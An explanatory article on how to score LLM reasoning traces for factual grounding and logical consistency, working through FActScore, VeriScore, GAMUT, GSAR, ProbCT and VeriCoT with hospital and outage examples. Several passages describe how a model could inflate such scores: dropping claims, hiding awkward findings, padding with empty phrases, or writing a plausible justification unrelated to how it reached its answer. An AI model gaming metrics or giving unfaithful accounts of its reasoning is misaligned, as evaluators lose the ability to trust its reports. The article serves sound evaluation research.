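# Combining Factual Grounding and Logical Consistency in Scores for LLM Reasoning

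## What grounding and logical consistency each measure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a problem with several parts, it often writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can be faulty even when the answer is correct. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a result from an earlier benchmark that 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, came with faulty reasoning. Evaluators therefore grade the written reasoning too. They can measure grounding by comparing the claims in the reasoning with evidence, or logical consistency by testing whether the claims fit together under explicit rules. A composite score combines the two results in one number.

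### Basic terms

Lee and Hockenmaier divide what an evaluator sees into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query contains the question and any documents retrieved for it. The **reasoning trace** is the series of steps that follows, and the answer can be a sentence such as "Therefore, John ate 15 apples." The scores discussed here apply to finished traces. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, call this offline evaluation. Online evaluation uses signals such as word probabilities while the model is still writing.

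An **atomic claim** is a short statement carrying one piece of information, extracted from a longer answer so that an evaluator can check it alone. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives "France is located in Europe" as an easy example. *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against health records, adds that the claim should be indivisible, with a subject, a predicate and an object. Real sentences are harder to divide this way, as *TriQua* shows with "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Reducing this to the population figure removes the date and the exclusion that make it checkable, but if it is kept whole, an error in the year alone makes the entire claim fail.

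*FactReasoner* (2025) instructs its claim extractor to copy the text's factual errors unchanged and allows the extracted claims to contradict one another. If the extractor corrected the text, it would remove the faults an evaluator is looking for. Because these faults are kept, the same list of claims can be used to measure both grounding and consistency for a composite score.

**Evidence** is any text or data the evaluator accepts as a reference, such as an encyclopaedia article that gives 1955 as the year Einstein died.

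**Entailment** is the relation in which one statement must be true if certain others are. For example, "a girl is swinging on a swing with blue ropes" entails "a girl is swinging". Language researchers usually relax this to what a typical reader would infer. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) labels each claim as entailed by a premise, contradicting it, or neutral. If the premise says that some men in a courtyard are reading books and others are talking, a claim that they are throwing the books contradicts it. If the premise says that swimmers jump into a pool, a claim that they do so at a swim meet is neutral. A metric that detects only contradictions will accept neutral claims, even though the source doesn't support them.

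In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) give a strict and a loose definition of **contradiction**. Under the strict definition, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. Under the loose one, which they preferred for practical work, the sentences need only be extremely unlikely to both be true. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other only under the loose definition, since each could have sold the other a boat. A logic solver applies the strict definition, so it would accept the pair as consistent unless someone had written a rule against it.

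A step is **valid** if it follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid even though its premises are false. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true.

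### The two scores and the four cases

The grounding score G and the consistency score L are both shares, running from 0 to 1:

G = claims in the answer that the evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

L = applicable rules that the claims satisfy ÷ all applicable rules

G depends on the evidence supplied, so a true claim counts against an answer if the evidence omits it, and a false claim counts in its favour if the evidence contains the same error. L covers only applicable rules. For example, a rule that parts must add up to their total does not apply to an answer that mentions no total.

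Suppose the evidence is this description of a hospital: "Every surgical ward has its own pharmacy. No ward has a helipad. Ward A is a surgical ward. Ward B is a maternity ward and not a surgical one." Suppose also that the only rule in L is that any sentence beginning with "so" must follow logically from the answer's earlier sentences.

| Case | Answer | G | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | Every surgical ward has its own pharmacy. Ward A is a surgical ward. So ward A has its own pharmacy. | 3/3 | 1/1 |
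| High on G only | Every surgical ward has its own pharmacy. Ward A has its own pharmacy. So ward A is a surgical ward. | 3/3 | 0/1 |
| High on L only | Every surgical ward has a helipad. Ward B is a surgical ward. So ward B has a helipad. | 0/3 | 1/1 |
| Low on both | Every surgical ward has a helipad. Ward B has a helipad. So ward B is a surgical ward. | 0/3 | 0/1 |

Everything in the answer that is high on G only is true, but the inference reaches its conclusion by luck, since a maternity ward could have a pharmacy too. The same pattern can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball.

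These values of L depend on the evaluator's choice of rules and premises. If the evaluator added a second rule, that no two claims may contradict each other, all four answers would satisfy it, and the two scores of 0 would rise to 0.5 though the reasoning would be no better. If the validity check could take premises from the hospital description as well as from the answer, the faulty inference about ward A would pass, because the description lists ward A as surgical. Such a check would miss every bad inference whose conclusion the evidence entails.

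Logic also limits how far G and L can diverge. If the evidence does not contradict itself, and "supports" means "entails", then an answer with G = 1 cannot contain a contradiction, because any situation in which the evidence is true makes all the claims true together. A low L with a perfect G must then come from an invalid step. In practice it can also come from a mistake in the support check, or from sources that disagree. Such disagreement is common enough in news. Of 131 contradictory pairs that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from newswire, Wikipedia and similar material, 29% were clashes of numbers. One of their examples pairs a report of more than 50 civilians killed in Qana with an investigation that had confirmed 28 dead. An answer that repeated both figures would contradict itself even though each figure had a source.

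Nothing comparable limits the other direction. An invented story can satisfy every rule.

### The survey's four criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier's survey sorts the existing criteria for reasoning traces into four groups, two of which correspond closely to G and L.

*Groundedness* is whether a step is factually true according to the query. A step that says the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago is ungrounded if the retrieved document gives his birthplace as New York. The question counts as part of the query, so a step that miscopies a number from a word problem is also ungrounded. G can detect this error only if the evaluator includes the question in the evidence.

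A step is *valid* if it contains no errors. In factual reasoning, this usually means that the earlier steps entail it or, in weaker versions, that it does not contradict them. In mathematics, it means that the calculation is correct. A false sentence can fail both grounding and validity for separate reasons. "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives 1955, and it is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

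A step is *coherent* if earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 is unexplained. The survey still counts such a step as valid if a reader could eventually deduce it from the query and the earlier steps. It would fail under the stricter rule in the hospital example. Coherence is also the most subjective of the criteria. Two research groups annotating the same dataset disagreed on whether a step as trivial as "a part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

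*Utility* is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it is part of a solution, which many correct sums are not.

Groundedness and validity differ in definition, and an evaluator that measures one well may not measure the other well. The survey reports that on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, an evaluator's accuracy on one was only weakly related to its accuracy on the other. A classifier trained to detect entailment did well on groundedness but fell more than ten points behind prompted LLMs on validity. Newer judges show a similar gap. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on separate sets of answers for each type of error, using balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on flawed and on clean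 answers). The best result was 82.7% for conflict with a supplied source or lack of support from it, and 77.1% for contradictions inside a response or between its steps. One of the cheaper models missed 81% of the contradictions in a set of step-by-step reasoning. Because each error type was tested on different datasets, part of the gap may come from the datasets themselves.

Other papers use the survey's terms differently. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) adopts the four criteria but renames groundedness "factuality" and defines coherence as support from previous steps, which is close to the survey's "validity". In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), "factuality" covers both being true and being grounded in the problem. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, call a trace coherent when it has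 no detectable local errors and reserve "validity" for the logical soundness of the whole. The loosest usage is in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), where a trace with wrong numbers and logical errors still counts as coherent if it is a recognisable attempt at the question. A high "coherence" score therefore can't be interpreted without checking what the metric tests.

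### Four meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" is even less clearly defined. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 onward and found no commonly agreed definition, and some authors gave none. Four meanings need to be distinguished.

Research on automatic summarisation often uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with a source, so a summary is inconsistent if it contradicts the document. This is grounding, so it belongs in G.

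**Absence of contradiction within an answer.** *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, defines logical inconsistency as incompatible atomic propositions in one response. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives annotators a more usable test. Two passages contradict each other if they concern the same object under the same conditions, they cannot both be true, and the answer still asserts both. For example, an answer fails if it counts six circles in a picture and then lists three on the left and four on the right. Because the answer must still assert both claims, a model is not penalized for noticing a mistake and withdrawing it, as models with long traces frequently do.

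**Validity of each step.** Requiring each step to follow from what precedes it is stricter in one respect than testing for contradiction. "Ward A is a surgical ward, so it has thirty beds" contradicts nothing, but the conclusion does not follow. A rule set for L still needs both tests, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. An answer that asserts both that ward A is surgical and that it is not could therefore draw any conclusion and pass a check for validity alone.

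**Agreement between repeated samples.** The evaluator runs the model several times and compares the outputs. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a method that samples independent traces and measures, among other features, whether they converge on the same vocabulary. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses a related kind of stability by looking for questions that a model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in a paraphrase. Such tests can reveal uncertainty, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will do perfectly on them. The results also depend on the sampling method. Novikova and colleagues warn that settings that make word choice more random can exaggerate inconsistency.

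From here on, "consistency" without further description means absence of contradiction within an answer together with validity of its steps.

### What neither score measures

An answer can have G = 1 and L = 1 and still be useless. For example, a model asked how many beds ward A has might reply that ward A is a surgical ward and so has its own pharmacy. The evidence supports every claim and the inference holds, but the reply is irrelevant to the question. In the survey's terms, it lacks utility, which neither G nor L measures.

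G also does not measure completeness. It divides by the number of claims an answer makes, not the number it should have made, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. A one-line biography that gives only a correct birthplace gets a perfect G and outscores a full page with one wrong date. Some grounding metrics add a measure of recall to counter this.

Third, G and L do not measure whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call this faithfulness and propose testing it by intervention, which means changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. They cite 2023 experiments in which the answer could stay the same after heavy editing of the stated reasoning, including truncation and inserted errors, which suggests that the text was only loosely connected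 to the computation. They also cite a 2025 objection that many such tests are too strict, because a cue can influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. G and L cannot settle that dispute, since neither tests whether the text influenced the answer. A model could reach its answer by a shortcut and then write a supported, valid justification that played no part in it. It could also accurately report reasoning that was wrong, in which case the two scores would rank that report below the unfaithful justification.

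## Computing the grounding score

The grounding score G is a simple fraction, but an evaluator has to derive both of its numbers from prose, which takes five steps: splitting the answer into claims, restoring context that the claims have lost, retrieving evidence, labelling each claim and combining the labels. Suppose someone asks a model about ward A of the hospital in the earlier example, and the model replies, "Ward A is a surgical ward with its own pharmacy. It has a helipad and thirty beds."

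### From an answer to a number

Splitting this reply gives four claims. A checker cannot verify "It has a helipad" on its own because "it" could refer to anything, so the evaluator has to restore the name and write "Ward A has a helipad." *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from 2024 that do this at different points. SAFE extracts the claims, rewrites those with vague references, then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so the claims need no rewriting, and it extracts only claims that evidence could verify. It has no relevance check. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check also removed many verifiable claims.

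Next, the evaluator searches the evidence for passages that bear on each claim. This can fail when a claim needs more than one passage to support it. The pharmacy claim needs two sentences from the hospital description: every surgical ward has a pharmacy, and ward A is a surgical ward. If the search returns only one of them, the claim looks unsupported. The same happens when a checker reads a long document in separate pieces. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) had one checker read long documents in pieces of 500 tokens (word fragments), and it accepted claims about 6% less often. Claims whose wording drew on several pieces were affected most. On 8 of 11 datasets, the checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported for more than a tenth of these claims.

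The checker can be an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output) or a smaller classifier trained to label claims. In the example, it should accept the first two claims and reject the other two, so G = 2/4 = 0.5.

For a single answer, this division gives the score. With several answers, the evaluator can either pool the claims or average the scores. If one answer has 1 supported claim out of 1 and another has 10 out of 20, pooling gives 11/21, or 0.52, while averaging gives 0.75. The evaluator also has to decide how to score answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues tested a model whose training had reduced its answers to a few words, and most of those answers yielded no claims. On one set of questions, the model averaged 0.101 when answers without claims counted as 0 and 0.781 when they were left out.

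### FActScore and its three assumptions

SAFE and VeriScore both build on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it with open models and restate its formula:

FActScore = atomic facts that the knowledge source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the output

This score is G under another name. The original version graded biographies against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence into facts. For each fact, a retriever fetched the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model received those passages, then the fact and the question "True or False?" The program then counted how often the answer was "True".

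The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. But when two researchers on Amatya's team independently labelled the same claims using the same web evidence, they agreed on whether the evidence supported them in only 78% of cases.

The second assumption is that all facts are equally important, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. Repeated claims also distort the weighting. In one biography, VeriScore's extractor listed "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate claims, and the verifier marked both as supported.

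Finally, FActScore assumes that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The conflicting death tolls reported from Qana break this assumption. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting all three assumptions. An evaluator who applies the formula to news archives or medical records should check how far the assumptions hold there.

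VeriScore adds a measure of completeness, which FActScore lacks. It divides the number of supported claims by K, the number expected in a full answer, and caps the result at 1. It then takes the harmonic mean of this result and G to get a score called F1@K. K is usually the median number of claims among the models being compared, so each model's score depends on the others. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

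### Unsupported and contradicted claims

In the ward A reply, FActScore would give the helipad claim and the bed count the same label. According to the evidence, no ward has a helipad, but there is no evidence about beds. The bed count may well be true, and a better search might confirm it. If the evidence is right, the helipad claim is false and more searching won't change that.

A benchmark from Meta called GAMUT scores the two differently. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, and Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe how it works. GAMUT starts from a checklist of what a complete answer should contain, about 15 items per question, whereas FActScore starts from the claims in the answer. An LLM judge marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The researchers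 separated the last two because a single "not met" verdict would treat a cautious answer and a confidently wrong one alike. Their formula is:

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The result lies between −1 and 1. GAMUT computes it separately for three levels of importance and averages the three results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it also avoids FActScore's assumption that all facts matter equally.

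The same formula can score an answer's own claims if unsupported claims replace missing items. The ward A reply has two supported claims, one unsupported claim and one contradicted claim. The contradicted claim counts double, so it cancels the credit for the two supported claims and the score is (2 − 2) ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) = 0. If the evidence had not covered helipads, the contradicted claim would have been unsupported instead, and the score would have been 2/4 = 0.5.

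This penalty strongly affects the benchmark's results. GPT-5.4 met 39.5% of the checklist items and contradicted 4.5%, while Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% and contradicted 8.7%. Their final scores were 42.6 and 33.0 out of 100. If contradictions had counted only as omissions, the two models would have been about one point apart, based on the pooled percentages.

A checklist cannot replace claim-by-claim checking, though. GAMUT penalizes a false statement only if it conflicts with something on the list, so an answer can include invented details about other matters without penalty.

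### GSAR's weighted formula

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) is meant for AI agents that investigate computer outages and write reports on them. An LLM judge labels each claim in an answer as grounded, ungrounded (called unsupported here), contradicted or complementary. A complementary claim offers another perspective compatible with the rest, such as a second possible cause. Each claim also has an evidence weight that depends on where its support comes from. By default, the weight is 1.00 for a direct match with a tool's output and 0.60 for an inference.

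GSAR score = (grounded + complementary) ÷ (grounded + complementary + unsupported + ρ × contradicted)

Each word in the formula stands for the total evidence weight of the claims in that group. The penalty factor ρ lies between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5. Kamelhar works through a report with five claims:

| Claim | Label | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use on node X reached 97% at 14:02 | grounded | 1.00 |
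| The request rate dropped at the same time | grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely cause | unsupported | 0.60 |
| A region-wide network event is also plausible | complementary | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | contradicted | 0.60 |

The grounded and complementary claims add up to 2.80, so the score is 2.80 ÷ (2.80 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 2.80 ÷ 3.70 = 0.757. GSAR releases a report that scores at least 0.80 and starts a new investigation if the score is below 0.65. A report that scores in between, as this one does, goes back for rewriting.

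Kamelhar lists six properties of the formula. Some are weaker than their descriptions suggest, as small changes to the example show:

| Change to the report | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.757 |
| The last claim is unsupported instead of contradicted | 0.700 |
| The writer omits the last claim | 0.824 |
| The writer omits both faulty claims | 1.000 |
| The processor reading is an inference, not a tool result | 0.727 |

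The claim that the overload was brief is false, because a log shows that it lasted until 14:17. Yet the report scores higher with that log (0.757) than it would with no evidence either way (0.700). A ρ of 0.5 halves the weight of a contradicted claim, so the claim lowers the score less than an unsupported claim of the same type would, which is the reverse of GAMUT's ordering. Even at the maximum, ρ = 1, the two lower the score equally, as stated in Kamelhar's appendix. An evaluator who wants contradictions to lower the score more can set ρ above 1. With ρ = 2, the example scores 0.609, and all scores still stay between 0 and 1.

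Kamelhar also argues that keeping contradicted claims in the denominator prevents a writer from raising the score by silently omitting them. This rule does stop the evaluator from ignoring contradictions in the report, but the formula doesn't count claims the writer leaves out. In the example, omitting the last claim raises the score past the 0.80 needed for release. Often that is the right outcome, since deleting a false claim improves a report. But the score is the same if the writer hid an awkward finding, which can make a report misleading even when the evidence supports every claim in it.

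The evidence weights have a similar gap. Kamelhar claims in the main text that replacing a tool-verified claim with an inference always lowers the score, but the proof in the appendix requires that some other claim in the report has failed. If every claim is grounded, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is 1. Five inferences at 0.60 each give 3.0 ÷ 3.0, the same score as five tool readings. Dividing by the number of claims instead of their total weight would fix this, and the five inferences would score 0.60.

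### Removing the contradiction penalty

To test the penalty, Kamelhar set ρ to 0 and rescored 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset of short statements matched with Wikipedia sentences. The average score rose by 0.058 with three of the four LLM judges and by about 0.045 with the fourth, GPT-5.4. Kamelhar takes the close agreement as a sign that the effect does not depend on the judge.

Removing the penalty could not lower the score, because it takes a positive term out of the denominator. Much of the 0.058 increase may come from GSAR's programming convention of returning 0.5 when the denominator is zero. Each item in this test was a single short claim, so an item whose claim is contradicted scores 0 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. If 12% of the items were contradicted, that would account for the whole increase.

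In a second test, closer to real use, Kamelhar had a model write short summaries that mixed supported claims with overstatements. On 1,000 of these, removing the penalty raised the average score by only 0.016 to 0.037, depending on which of three judges did the labelling. But the share of summaries that GSAR would release rose by 8.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because many had been just below the threshold.

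Separate labels also depend on judges using them correctly. In the single-claim test, the four judges put only 31% to 37% of the claims that Wikipedia refutes into the contradicted group. Under GSAR's default settings, wrongly labeling such a claim unsupported penalizes it more heavily than labeling it contradicted.

### Errors in the labels

Even a well-designed formula gives a misleading score if the labels are wrong. Lage and Ostermann scored the same GPT-4 biographies with three combinations of models for extracting and checking claims, and got 73.1%, 59.9% and 50.1%. With a pass mark of 60%, GPT-4 would pass under only the first combination. The order of the ten models compared hardly changed, so a score from one fixed set-up can be useful for ranking even if its absolute level is arbitrary.

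Checkers with similar accuracy can also disagree about which claims are at fault. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4-turbo with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, on 14 datasets. Their balanced accuracies were 76.2% and 77.4%. On five of the datasets, both checkers rejected less than 50% of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Two checkers that each reject 20 claims, 12 of them the same, would have an overlap of 43% by this measure. A developer who used only one of these checkers to look for a model's mistakes would therefore find a different set of mistakes than with the other.

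Models with similar accuracy can have opposite tendencies. On questions written by experts, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the smaller model did nearly the reverse. The errors grow when an evaluator rejects a whole answer for one bad claim. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of bad claims by up to 12.9 percentage points and the share of bad summaries by up to 29.8.

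Some checkers give higher scores for wording that carries no information. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for phrases that were common in highly rated summaries and found "the document discusses". Four automatic metrics rated this phrase alone more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries it replaced. Adding such phrases to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one hand-picked case, the score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

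An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, was barely affected by these phrases, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source document. When the researchers altered documents to contradict well-known facts, in about 3% of cases it ranked a true summary that the document did not support above a false one that it did. The rate of the equivalent error with unaltered documents was 0.2%. The 3% rate is low, but it matters for G, which is supposed to depend only on the evidence supplied.

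The wording of the instructions also affects an LLM judge's scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five models on five versions of the same grading prompt, which human reviewers had rated as nearly the same in meaning. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Repeating one prompt gave 0.89. For groundedness, graded from 1 to 5, the five versions gave an average of 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. People who graded answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80 across the study's tasks. Groundedness was still the most consistent of the eight qualities tested, well ahead of correctness at 0.47. Rewording could also change which model ranked first, but the clearest reversals were in grading correctness, and the study did not test this for groundedness.

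Kamelhar compared GSAR scores based on GPT-5.4's labels with grades from Claude Opus 4.7, on samples of 50. For single claims the rank correlation was 0.53. For the summaries with deliberate overstatements it was −0.24, meaning that higher GSAR scores tended to go with lower grades in the sample, although with so few examples the true value could be about zero. One reason was that GPT-5.4 often counted statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications.

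### What the October 2026 reproducibility study found

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, and found that the choice of evidence, judge or recall setting changed the scores more than any of the methods did. Part of the problem was randomness in the first step, extracting claims. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

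The choice of evidence affected the score more. Biographies from the untrained model had an average precision (the same quantity as G) of 0.351 when checked against web search results, but 0.140 when checked against each person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia also moved two of the trained models from below the untrained one to above it in the ranking.

VeriScore also gave credit for claims that had nothing to do with the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. Nearly all of its claims counted as supported. For the models that wrote long answers, using an LLM to filter out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual questions.

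The researchers then checked the automatic labels by hand on a sample of 300 claims. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. This suggests that it underestimates precision, because many of the rejected claims did have support. The relevance filter was also right more often about the claims it kept (99%) than about those it removed (55%), so adding it corrects some errors but introduces others by discarding relevant claims.

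Human labels can also correct the score. Godbole and Jia found that using a small hand-labelled sample to adjust a checker's cut-off for accepting claims brought its estimate of the error rate closer to the true rate. The sample has to come from the evaluator's own material, because the same checker overestimated errors on some datasets and underestimated them on others.

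## Building the rule-based consistency check

To compute L, an evaluator needs a set of rules and a way to test an answer's claims against them. The evaluator can write the rules in advance and count how many the answer breaks, or translate each reasoning step into logical notation and run a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. Counting takes less computation, but it catches only the errors that the prewritten rules cover.

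### Counting broken rules

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, wrote each rule as a condition and a consequence. They tested models that label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Under one of their rules, if sentence 1 entails sentence 2, and sentence 2 contradicts sentence 3, then sentence 1 must contradict sentence 3. For example, if a model labels "John is on a train to Berlin" as entailing "John is traveling to Berlin", and labels "John is traveling to Berlin" as contradicting "John is having lunch in Berlin", it must also label the first sentence as contradicting the third. A version of the language model BERT scored about 90% on a standard test of such labels but broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where its own labels met the condition.

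That 46% is a conditional violation rate. For a single answer, the equivalent is:

violation rate = broken rules ÷ rules whose condition the answer meets

L is then 1 minus this rate. The formula in the 2019 paper counts groups of sentences, so a group that breaks three rules counts the same as a group that breaks one. Counting individual rules gives more detail about a single answer.

Suppose a model writes, "Ward A is a surgical ward with an operating theatre and its own pharmacy. As it has no pharmacy, its nurses collect medicines from ward B." The evaluator has four rules:

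| Type | Rule | Condition met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | A surgical ward has an operating theatre. | yes | satisfied |
| Negation | If the answer gives a ward a pharmacy, it must not also deny that the ward has one. | yes | broken |
| Mutual exclusion | A surgical ward is not a maternity ward. | yes | satisfied |
| Implication | A ward with a helipad has a lift to the roof. | no | not applicable |

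The violation rate is 1/3, so L = 0.67. Dividing by all four rules would give L = 0.75, because it would count the helipad rule as satisfied when that rule doesn't apply to the answer.

Now suppose the reply is "Ward A provides excellent care to everyone who needs it." This meets none of the rules' conditions, so its violation rate is 0/0, which is undefined. A program that looks for broken rules will find none and could report L = 1, which would score this empty reply above the informative one. This mistake is easy to make because classical logic treats an "if ... then" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The evaluator should record such a reply as untested and always publish the number of applicable rules next to L.

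Written answers can also omit information needed to check a rule. Li and colleagues did not face this problem because their models had to label every pair. If the reply about ward A had not mentioned an operating theatre, it would have neither satisfied nor broken the first rule. The evaluator can ask the model a follow-up question or treat the rule as untested. Counting the omission as a violation would penalize short answers for not listing everything that follows from them.

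A model can also reduce its violations by predicting neutral more often. When Li and colleagues trained BERT to respect their rules, the share of all sentence triples that broke the Berlin rule fell from 1.8% to 0.2%. But among the triples that met the rule's condition, the share only fell from 49.6% to 46.5%. The model had started to label far more pairs neutral, so fewer triples met the condition. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that about 3.6% met it before this training and about 0.4% after. Violations of some other rules fell on both measures, so the training did more than increase neutral predictions. Without any labelled examples, though, the training could push every prediction towards neutral, which breaks no rules.

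### ProbCT's results for current rules

ProbCT, a newer set of tests, applies rules to a model's next-word probabilities. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was generated from databases of facts, with roughly 500 to 1,000 examples for each type of rule. If a model rates "dog" as a plausible way to complete "A Golden Retriever is a", it should also rate "mammal" as plausible. It should rate exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile" as plausible, and it should rate "dog" as plausible after only one of "is a" and "is not a".

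Some rules are easier to satisfy by luck. Two claims can be true or false in four combinations. An implication holds in three of them, and a rule that exactly one claim is true holds in two. ProbCT therefore uses chance levels of 0.75 and 0.5 and corrects for them:

corrected score = (probability that the rule holds − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Suppose a model gives "dog" a 0.9 probability of being plausible and "mammal" 0.6. The implication fails only if "dog" is plausible and "mammal" is not, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with a probability of 0.64, which is below the chance level, so the corrected score is −0.44.

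Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. All were pre-trained to predict text but not yet trained as assistants. The table gives the share of examples on which they beat chance.

| Rule | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | 45.2% | 82.8% |
| Transitivity (a chain of two implications) | 35.2% | 81.0% |
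| Negation | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Mutual exclusion between kinds of thing | 48.7% | 68.2% |
| Mutual exclusion between places | 9.1% | 31.5% |

Larger models often did worse on implication. Gemma's score fell from 79.7% for the smallest version to 45.2% for the largest. The researchers found that larger models tended to put more probability on the specific word than on the general one. This matches ordinary usage, since people usually call a golden retriever a dog, not a mammal. The researchers warn against concluding that the larger models reason less well.

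The chance correction also does not fix the empty-condition problem. If a model gives "dog" a probability of only 0.02, the implication holds with probability at least 0.98, and the corrected score is at least 0.92 whatever probability the model gives "mammal". A model that has not learned what a golden retriever is can therefore score very high. These results are useful for comparing rules, but they do not estimate L for the written answers of today's much larger assistants.

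### VeriCoT's procedure

Nobody can write rules in advance for every inference that might appear in a free-form answer. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, test the inferences themselves. Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a growing list of accepted statements and takes the steps of a reasoning trace in order:

1. **Formalise the step.** An LLM translates it into a formula, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps and adding new terms where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step untranslatable.
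2. **Test for contradiction.** A solver called Z3 checks whether the accepted statements imply that the step is false. If they do, the step is contradictory.
3. **Test for entailment.** The solver checks whether the accepted statements imply the step. If they do, it passes and joins the list.
4. **Supply premises.** If the statements imply neither the step nor its opposite, an LLM looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. It translates them too, and VeriCoT discards any that clash with the list. If the step now follows, it passes. Otherwise it is ungrounded.

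Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. According to the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent.

| Step in the answer | Premise that VeriCoT supplies | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | question |
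| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. | common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | document |
| Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. | None needed | |

The second step becomes the formula age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver can derive this from a birth year only after the LLM supplies a premise relating birth year to age. The third step misstates the document's age limit, but it passes the consistency check because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.

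The example also shows how easily a formula can differ from what its author intended. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at no more than 15, the solver would have reported a contradiction with the age premise. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 10 satisfies both statements, so the solver would find no contradiction and the step would be ungrounded. To get a contradiction, the LLM would have to add a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one. The step fails either way, but a score that penalizes contradictions more heavily than ungrounded steps, as GAMUT's does, would apply the wrong penalty.

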